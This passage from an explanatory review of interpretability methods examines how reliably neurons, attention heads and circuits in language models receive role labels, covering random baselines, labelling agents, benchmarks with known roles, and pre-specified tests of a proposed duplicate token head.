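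Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. If some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations matched a concept such as numbers or locations, and swapped the activations of the highest-ranked ones. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping random neurons. Ranking neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked much better, although that ranking had the advantage of using the test inputs. They found no task on which a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

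Some labels are too vague to be proved wrong. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That label fits a neuron that activates on "mozzarella", but it can also be defended if the neuron doesn't, by saying that mozzarella isn't closely enough related to pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English, because a program would determine whether "mozzarella" is covered.

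A label can also depend on which dataset supplied the strongly activating examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) described neurons that seemed to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Scoring the labels on held-out text from the same dataset would not reveal this, because each label would predict activations well on its own dataset. Naming an attention head after sentences about giving someone a drink would be a similar mistake.

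### Good scores from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested the scoring method on models with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did with probes. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many rarely active features, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote and tested explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder.

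In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The random networks scored noticeably lower only in small models. In another control, the team gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance. The method can therefore produce low scores, but a network that has learned nothing doesn't necessarily get one.

The likely reason is that many features respond to just one word. A random network still turns each word into its own vector, so a feature for "love" is easy to find and describe. To check this, the team measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

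$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$ in the feature's strongest examples. (Base 2 gives the result in bits.) A feature that responds only to "love" has $H = 0$, and one that responds equally to eight words has $H = 3$. In the trained models, $H$ rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

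"Responds to the word 'love'" may accurately describe a feature in a random network. But it doesn't imply that training produced a component for this purpose, which is what people usually take a role label to mean. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they recommend routinely using a random baseline. For the model in *Sparse Transformer*, such a baseline would show how much of the 86.6% comes from what the network learned and how much from its design.

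### An agent that labels circuits

For circuits, researchers have also let a language model design its own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to label the components of six published circuits. Two perform the indirect object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, name an object's colour, and track which object is in which box.

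The agent analysed one component at a time. It could inspect attention patterns, run activation patching, and use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate result to see which words score highest. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose the next experiments, including prompts it wrote itself. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by role.

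GPT-5 judged the agent's description of each component by choosing the matching one from the circuit's published descriptions. The agent usually did well, though rarely perfectly. A simpler system, which read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well.

This test is easy in some cases. The year-comparison circuit has only two published groups, one containing only attention heads and the other only MLPs, so a description that mentions where the component attends is enough to identify the right group.

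A judge who has to choose among six descriptions could reasonably match the agent's description of head 9.9 to "name mover", the head's known role, because it is the closest option. But the agent's description has several problems. According to the agent, the head identifies the human recipient of an action, works when "to" follows a verb such as "give", and fails for non-human entities such as companies. This attributes the whole circuit's function to one head, since the subject-inhibition heads steer 9.9 away from the repeated name. It also fits badly with Wang and colleagues' finding that most name movers help to continue repeated random tokens, which contain no verbs or recipients. The agent also reported that patching the head did not transfer particular names, which is hard to reconcile with a head that copies them.

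### Errors in the answer key

Agreement with published labels is a good measure only if the labels are right. The agent did not consistently find the expected pattern in head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which Tigges and colleagues had labelled a previous token head. Haklay and colleagues therefore checked the head on ordinary text, where it favoured the previous token only 42% of the time.

A rate of 42% seems to count against the label, but it should be compared with the rates of other heads in the model. In a long text, a head that doesn't track the previous token would rarely give it the most attention, so 42% may still be among the highest rates. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for their own previous token heads by ranking the heads in GPT-2 small. Nobody had said in advance what rate a previous token head needs, so readers can disagree about whether 42% refutes the label or weakly supports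 it.

The box-tracking circuit in Llama-7B has a bigger problem. Its prompts list objects in boxes and end with something like "Box C contains the". The original researchers labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which supposedly find the right object and copy it to the answer. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples:

- Only 12 heads gave the correct object the most attention in at least half of the examples. The rates ranged from 2% to 90%.
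- Five heads favoured a wrong object from the prompt more than half of the time.
- Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt rarely helped. It raised the right answer's probability by at least one percentage point in 3–18% of examples, depending on the head.

Head 24.5 gave the correct object the most attention in 17% of examples, and its output most favoured a wrong object in 66%. Each prompt contained seven objects, so a random choice would be right about 14% of the time. Head 24.5 may therefore copy objects without selecting the correct one, in which case half of its label is wrong. Head 14.13 gave the correct object the most attention in only 2% of examples, but its output never favoured a wrong object, so it probably does something else. An agent that described these heads correctly would get a lower score for disagreeing with the published label.

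### Labels recalled from memory

The labelling model may also have seen the published roles in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any results, it correctly listed all three name movers and all four subject-inhibition heads, but its list of duplicate token heads included two that don't belong there. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, with more mistakes.

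Language models can learn a component's label from published papers, which is a serious problem for treating their agreement as replication. If a second research team independently labels head 9.9 a name mover, that supports the first team's label, but a language model that learned the label from the first team's paper adds no evidence by repeating it.

Memorised labels are hard to spot in the agent's work. Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis, most of its descriptions used different terms from the paper, and its answers contained errors. However, one description from the simpler system contained the phrase "name mover". For the box-tracking circuit, Claude denied knowing the published result but guessed a similar algorithm from a single example prompt. A model can match published results by guessing as easily as by remembering them, especially since the literature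 covers only a few well-studied tasks.

To see whether the systems used the evidence at all, the team corrupted it. They shuffled the results of each experiment and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{real result} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled result}$$

Both systems got much worse once the noise level $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. A system that worked purely from memory would do equally well at every noise level, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

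Below that level, performance hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the real peak shrinks to about 0.24, while the shuffled copy puts a false peak of about 0.56 on another word. On one prompt, the larger peak is therefore on the wrong word. Across ten prompts, the false peak would move around while the smaller one stayed on the recipient, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. A reader who already knew the answer could find it too, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. A more decisive test would show the agent head 9.9's name with the real results from a different head, so that memory and evidence supported different labels.

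### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published labels. If two heads have the same role, giving one the other's weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the query-key weights, then separately the output-value weights, and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved on 40 prompts:

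$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The team then used silhouette scores to check whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

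$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$, the score is 0.2. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads in each circuit.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
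| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always scored higher than random ones, so they reflect something real about the heads. But their scores are low, and for object colours the average head is barely closer to its own group than to the next closest group. The agent's best grouping of the acronym heads scored almost twice as high as the published grouping, though this comparison favours the agent because it uses the best of several runs.

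The measure is appealing because it depends on an intervention rather than on anyone's opinion. But like faithfulness and the other circuit criteria, it doesn't test the labels, so swapping two groups' labels wouldn't change any score.

Two heads can also be close for reasons unrelated to their role. If neither has much effect on the output, swapping them changes little, whatever their roles. Heads from neighbouring layers may also be easier to exchange because they receive similar inputs, and the published groups in the indirect object circuit mostly consist of such heads. The random groups were the same size as the agent's but mixed early and late heads. Random groups of heads from neighbouring layers would be a fairer comparison.

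### Transformers built from a program

Both the published labels and the swap measure leave the true roles unknown. Researchers can avoid this by specifying the roles first and then building the network. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so every component's role follows from the source code. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can compute.

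One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. At position $i$,

$$y_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} \mathbb{1}[\,\text{token}_j = \text{x}\,].$$

The program first uses an MLP to mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages the marks by attending equally to all positions so far.

Weights compiled by Tracr look very different from those of a trained network. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains new transformers to carry out the same programs. The training uses interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs in both the compiled and the new network, and penalises the new network when the effects differ. It also penalises contributions from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of ordinary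 trained transformers, but the components' roles still come from the program.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan and colleagues used these models to create AgenticInterpBench, a test for agents that label components. It contains 84 circuits with 163 components. They traced each component back to a variable in the program and gave it a written description and one of five tags. In the example above, the MLP is an "indicator" and the head is an "aggregator". The other tags are "mapper" (transforms each position separately), "combiner" (merges several signals) and "router" (moves content between positions). They left out InterpBench's two indirect object models because agents might remember that circuit.

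Their own agent, HyVE, tests each hypothesis about a component with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. It receives the five tags only after analysing every component. The table gives the results for four language models. For description quality, two language-model judges rated each description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the team kept the lower rating.

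| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A correct tag is weak evidence that an agent has understood a component, because two tags cover most of the benchmark. Every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and most are aggregators. Every MLP is a mapper, a combiner or an indicator, and most are mappers. Someone who always guessed "aggregator" for heads and "mapper" for MLPs would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 0.64. Qwen's score of 0.67 is only slightly higher, though the agents didn't know how common each tag was.

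The descriptions are more informative because more of their details can be wrong. In the "x" example, HyVE described the head as an aggregator that attends mainly to positions containing "x". The "aggregator" tag is correct, but the mechanism is wrong, because a head that averaged the marks only at "x" positions would output 1 as soon as an "x" had appeared.

### Where the agents go wrong

The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, a researcher rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94 out of 2. Most problems arose when the agents tried to test their hypotheses.

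Some tests were very unlikely to fail. For example, HyVE planned to check its account of the averaging head by ablating the head and seeing how the model's answer changed. The benchmark gives agents only components already known to matter to the task, so ablation was almost guaranteed to damage the answer. This is an automated case of definitional circularity, and the human raters gave the plan only partial credit. A better test would change a single mark from 0 to 1. If the head averages, the answer at position $i$ should rise by $1/i$, whichever earlier position the researcher changes.

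GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, averaging 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans averaged only 1.24. The plan ratings are rough because the two human raters agreed only modestly. Most of the code errors were ordinary programming mistakes that newer models may avoid.

Testing also improved accuracy only modestly. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct tags fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini and rose by 1 point for Qwen. They also compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 of them, relied on observation in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the network in 4. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE, but its component labels were worse.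 Even on a benchmark with perfect answers, then, an agent can get credit for a guess unless someone also checks how it reached its label.

### What known roles can settle

Models with known roles are the only direct way to measure how often a labelling procedure is wrong. When an agent and a paper disagree about GPT-2, either may be wrong, but an agent that reports selective attention in an InterpBench model where the program specifies equal attention has made an error. A procedure that makes many such errors on tiny networks doesn't deserve much trust on large ones.

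Success on these models is weaker evidence, because their circuits average fewer than two components each and training forced each component to match a variable in a program. A natural network need not be organized this way. Bushnaq and colleagues found attention mechanisms spread across several heads, but the benchmark has none, since each of its components has exactly one role. An agent could score perfectly on it and still give neat but false labels to heads that perform several roles or only part of one.

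Khan and colleagues' trial on a natural model suggests that benchmark scores may not carry over to such models. They ran HyVE on ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. They included four as decoys, which looked important under the logit lens or in the original circuit but had little causal effect. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, mainly because it treated signals that correlated with the answer as causes of it.

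Claude's work on head 16.1 is an example of a useful test. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, which implied that removing it would reduce accuracy. Removing it had no effect, so Claude rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. If so, removing it would reduce accuracy only when two other heads were also missing, and the next experiment found that loss. Claude's description matched the reference label, but the team had written that label from its own interventions on the model. There was no source program to check the label against, so the eight correct descriptions again measure agreement with human labels.

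## Stating the role and the failing result in advance

Claude's test of head 16.1 was useful because the hypothesis implied a particular result before the experiment ran. But even a good test leaves choices open, such as the metric, the type of ablation, the threshold and the prompts. Different reasonable choices can give different answers, and a researcher who chooses after seeing the results may unintentionally pick the version that supports the label.

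The choice of metric alone can reverse a result. Suppose "Mary", the right answer, and "John" both have a logit of 1, and the only other candidate word has a logit of 2. Patching a head raises "Mary" by 1 and "John" by 1.5. The probability of "Mary" rises from 0.21 to 0.27, so the head seems to support the right answer, but the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") falls from 0 to −0.5. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented medical audit in which some components seem to help a model recognise heart attacks when the researchers measure probability. The same components have little or no effect on the logit difference, so the auditors reject the claim.

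### How far reasonable choices change the answer

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much methodological choices matter when researchers search for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The study varied the search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample of prompts, using only options from published software. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

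There were 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to claim $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits lead to different claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

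The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", had a 41.1% share, and "late layers, sparse" came second with 28.5%.

These figures overstate the disagreement. Mahale's counts imply that about two thirds of the "early, distributed" claims came from circuits with 10,000 connections, almost a third of the model's total. Most of the "late, sparse" claims seem to have come from circuits with only ten connections. Two analysts with such different circuits would probably notice that they weren't describing the same thing.

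When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The largest circuits, which all led to the same claim, lower this average. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, 34–58% of same-size pairs led to different claims about layers and size class. The discovered circuits still contained some information, since random circuits of matching size disagreed more often.

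No single choice explains the disagreement. The largest effect came from using the same metric throughout, which lowered the overall figure from 73.2% to 59.4%. The study covers one model and one task, and its claims are about layers and size rather than roles. The label "name mover" could be right for head 9.9 even if the other heads in the circuit change with every setting, but a researcher who tests a label makes many of the same choices.

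Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the data and the settings separately, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled prompts from the same dataset and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

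Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about comparing years, Méloux and colleagues changed how they averaged the scores and what they used to replace activations. The resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared 3 of the 35 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.086. The overlap was similarly low on the indirect object task in the same model, but those circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are poor evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

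Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When the team calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. A weak connection can therefore enter or leave a circuit when the prompts change, even if the method makes no errors.

The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) removed half of the units from one layer of a network that recognised handwritten digits, then compared the smaller network with the original while swapping units' activations between images. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Whether the smaller network is "faithful" therefore depends on which interventions the claim covers.

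Choosing the settings in advance prevents a researcher from picking the most favorable result afterward, but it doesn't make those settings right. Someone could register an unusual metric under which a role label passes, even though it would fail under every other metric. Researchers therefore also need to report the results under other reasonable settings.

### Proposals for stricter testing

Mechanistic Validity has the strictest rule. Researchers must state in advance what result would refute their claim, including the metric and dataset. Otherwise the claim remains "Proposed", the lowest of five verdicts, however strong the later evidence is. The website also warns against metric switching, in which researchers register a threshold for one metric but report another when the first gives a disappointing result. For labels, it adopts the philosopher Carl Hempel's requirement that a theoretical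 term have a rule connecting it to measurements. The label "name mover", for example, would need a list of conditions that a head must meet to count as one.

Hempel's requirement is the most useful part for role labels. The ban on any higher verdict is too strict, because under it the name movers' copy scores would earn no credit, even though they would have passed almost any threshold. A threshold set in advance can still be useless. In the website's example, a claim is refuted if interchange intervention accuracy falls below 0.10, but even a component that does nothing can exceed that if enough of the swaps predict no change.

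The website is not peer-reviewed, so its figures warrant caution. It gives overlaps of 0.61 and 0.67 between circuits found from weights and circuits found by patching, but these are worked examples rather than experimental results. Its descriptions of papers also need checking. For instance, Mechanistic Validity describes the 76.9% figure for head 10.7 as a share of cases in a "curated prompt distribution", but McDougall and colleagues measured a share of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

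Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, to name the strategy that supports it. They also want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

None of the ten audited papers had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. One person coded the papers, and the sample wasn't random, so the audit doesn't show how common the omission is. A follow-up with 30 papers also reported no such sections, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details about each paper, so they could not have found one.

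Listing assumptions is particularly useful for role labels because it limits the excuses a researcher can make after a failure. If a head fails a test on random tokens, the researcher can fairly respond that it only works on real sentences, provided they listed that assumption and a way to check it before the test. The defence is much weaker if they thought of it afterwards.

Asiaee deals with another common habit, which is to check the results during an experiment and stop when they look good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval that allows any number of checks extends this far on each side of the average:

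$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests so far and $\delta$ is the total error rate, such as 0.05. After 1,000 tests, the interval extends 0.095 on each side, compared with 0.043 for the equivalent interval with a fixed number of tests.

A second method usually needs far fewer tests and works like a series of bets. To check whether the true average could be $m$, the researcher starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by $1+\lambda(x-m)$ after each score $x$. The researcher must choose the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the score. If the average really is $m$, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With $m = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and scores of 0.9, the money grows by 20% each time and passes 20 after 17 scores, which rules out an average of 0.5.

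On the indirect object task, Asiaee used this method to show that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the normal logit difference. This took 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for the simpler interval. The method also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for this.

These guarantees apply to one quantity that the researcher defined beforehand. The researcher can change which interventions to sample, but can't change the label halfway through and keep the evidence collected so far. Testing several labels requires a correction, such as Bonferroni's. Asiaee acknowledges that a precise estimate doesn't show that the metric captures the right mechanism.

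Lan and colleagues would rely more on review after publication. They propose a platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how small networks perform group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

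They also built a simple auditing tool in which a language model checks a written explanation for evidence on points such as necessity, robustness and random baselines. A made-up summary of the indirect object circuit passed most of the checks. The tool checks whether the text reports evidence, which is much easier than judging whether the evidence is sound. It does not check whether the role labels are correct.

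### A specification for a duplicate token head

Suppose a researcher studying the Mary and John sentences finds a head that attends from the second "John" to the first. They want to call it a duplicate token head. Before testing the label, they could write the following role specification, in which the sample sizes and pass marks are illustrative.

The claim is that when a token has occurred before, the head attends to the earlier occurrence because the two tokens are identical, and tells later heads where that occurrence was. To test the first half, the researcher generates 1,000 sequences of 100 different random tokens. In each sequence $s$, they pick a position $i_s$ between 10 and 90 and replace the last token with a copy of the token there. The main measurement is the average attention from the last token to its earlier occurrence:

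$$D = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{s=1}^{1000} a^{(s)}_{100,\,i_s}$$

A head that attended equally to every token would score 0.01. Few heads do this, so the researcher also needs a baseline for the head being tested. They replace the earlier occurrence with an unrelated token, leave the rest of the sequence unchanged, and measure the head's attention to the same position. The average of these measurements is $C$.

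Varying the position matters because a random sequence shown twice would put every earlier occurrence the same distance back, and a head that always attended that far back would get a perfect score.

The table shows how the specification tests three rival labels. To test the last label, the researcher builds another 1,000 sequences containing words with close synonyms.

| Rival label | Extra measurement | What the rival predicts | Pass mark |
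|---|---|---|---|
| Positional head: attends to a fixed position or distance | $C$, attention to the same position without a repeated token | $C$ is about equal to $D$ | $D - C$ at least 0.20 |
| Induction head: attends to the token after the earlier occurrence | $I$, attention to that next token | $I$ is larger than $D$ | $D - I$ at least 0.20 |
| Same-meaning head: attends to words with similar meanings | $W$, attention from "sofa" to an earlier "sofa"; $M$, attention from "sofa" to an earlier "couch" | $M$ is about equal to $W$ | $W - M$ at least 0.20 |

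The researcher runs the same tests on the 35 other heads in the same layer and the two adjacent layers. At most three of them may pass all three tests. If genuine duplicate token heads always pass, a pass then multiplies the odds that the label is right by at least about 12.

The second half of the claim needs an intervention on the original task. The researcher replaces the head's output only along its route to the subject-inhibition heads, then measures how much the name movers' attention to "Mary" falls. They do this with two kinds of source sentence:

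- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" changes the position of the first "John" but not the repeated name.
- "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" changes the repeated name but not its position.

If the head sends position, the first replacement should have a larger effect. The prediction passes if the difference is at least 0.05. The search that found the head may have guaranteed that replacing its output does some damage, but it didn't guarantee that position would matter more than the name.

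For each pass mark, the head passes if the whole 95% interval is above the mark and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the mark, the result is undecided. With 1,000 sequences, the intervals for the attention tests extend at most 0.09 on each side of the estimate. The intervention test has a smaller pass mark, so it needs a narrower interval, and about 20,000 sentences are needed to reduce the 0.09 to 0.02.

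If the head fails any of the three attention tests, the label is refuted. If it fails only the intervention, the claim about what the head sends is refuted, but the narrower label "attends to duplicate tokens" may still be correct. Because the head must pass every test, adding tests doesn't make a false label more likely to pass, but it makes a true label more likely to fail by chance.

The specification assumes that heads work normally on random tokens. To check this, the researcher can first run the sequences on heads 0.1 and 3.0 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues found to attend strongly to repeated random tokens. If those heads show no difference between $D$ and $C$, the test is probably flawed.

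### Two invented heads

The table applies the specification to two invented heads, P and Q. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Measurement | Pass mark | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first "John" on the selection sentences | None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Attention to the earlier occurrence, $D$ | None | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| $D - C$ (against "positional") | At least 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
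| $D - I$ (against "induction") | At least 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| $W - M$ (against "same meaning") | At least 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Neighbouring heads that pass all three attention tests | At most 3 of 35 | 2 | 3 |
| Effect of changing position minus effect of changing the name | At least 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Head P passes every test. Head Q looks the same as head P on the selection sentences but fails one test. It attends to "couch" almost as much as to an earlier "sofa", and the interval for the difference, from −0.04 to 0.14, is entirely below the pass mark. The label "duplicate token head" is therefore wrong for head Q.

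Repeated random sequences alone would not have revealed this, because a repeated token always has the same meaning as its earlier occurrence. Without a specification, the researcher might have kept the label by calling Q a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, but they had agreed in advance that this result would count against it. The better label, "same-meaning head", is a new hypothesis, and the researcher needs new word pairs to test it because the old ones suggested it.

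### Objections to deciding in advance

Researchers can specify a role after the exploration that suggested the label, as long as they do so before the test. This answers the objection that nobody can register a discovery in advance. In interpretability, the exploration and the test can be as little as an afternoon apart.

Researchers also need an honest way to change a plan that goes wrong. Mahale kept a dated log of every deviation and recorded whether each decision came before or after the affected result. One of the seven search objectives crashed on all 220 of its runs, so Mahale left it out and reported the failure instead of repairing the software under test.

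The 0.20 threshold is arbitrary, since nothing about transformers implies that a duplicate token head must meet it. Méloux and colleagues similarly describe their suggested standard for a stable circuit, an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples, as tentative. A researcher can still check how much the choice matters. Head P would pass at any threshold up to 0.40, and head Q would fail at any threshold above 0.14, so every threshold between those values gives the same two results.

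If the verdict depends on the exact threshold, the researcher should say so and avoid a firm label. They could also set better thresholds by running the tests on models whose components have known roles and finding which thresholds separate true labels from false ones.

The strongest objection is that a rough label may be good enough. An engineer deciding which heads to remove doesn't need to know whether they respond to identical tokens or similar meanings. Lan and colleagues answer a similar argument about steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations) by pointing out that someone still has to define what "steers well" means and check it on realistic cases.

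An engineer who has tested the effect of removing a head can justify removing it by that test, whatever the head is called. So that reply, though right about steering, doesn't show that the engineer needs a precise role label. As with the rival labels for a name mover, precision matters once someone uses the label to predict a case they haven't tested.

Researchers may also treat the specification as a formality and write tests that can't fail. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk for their own proposal and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. For role specifications, a reviewer can ask which rival labels each test would rule out, since a test that rules out none doesn't support the chosen label.

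### What a paper can still do after the fact

Most published labels came without a specification, but researchers can still write one. GPT-2 small hasn't changed since Wang and colleagues studied it, so a team could write a specification for head 3.0 now and then test it on prompts nobody has tried. The team would know the earlier findings, so the test wouldn't be blind, but tests such as the one with synonyms could still give an unexpected result.

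If the authors can't run new tests, they should at least disclose that they chose the criteria after seeing the data, as Mechanistic Validity requires. They can also report how the result changes with the settings, such as by computing the copy score with other cut-offs as well as the top five. They can also resample the prompts and report how often the head gets the same label.

If the existing data fit several labels, the paper can list them and refer to the head by its number until someone tests them. Other researchers can then run the tests and report the results without writing a full paper. Lan and colleagues mention a researcher who applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit and posted the results in an online comment. The explanation recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Stating beforehand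 how much the explanation should recover would have made them easier to interpret.
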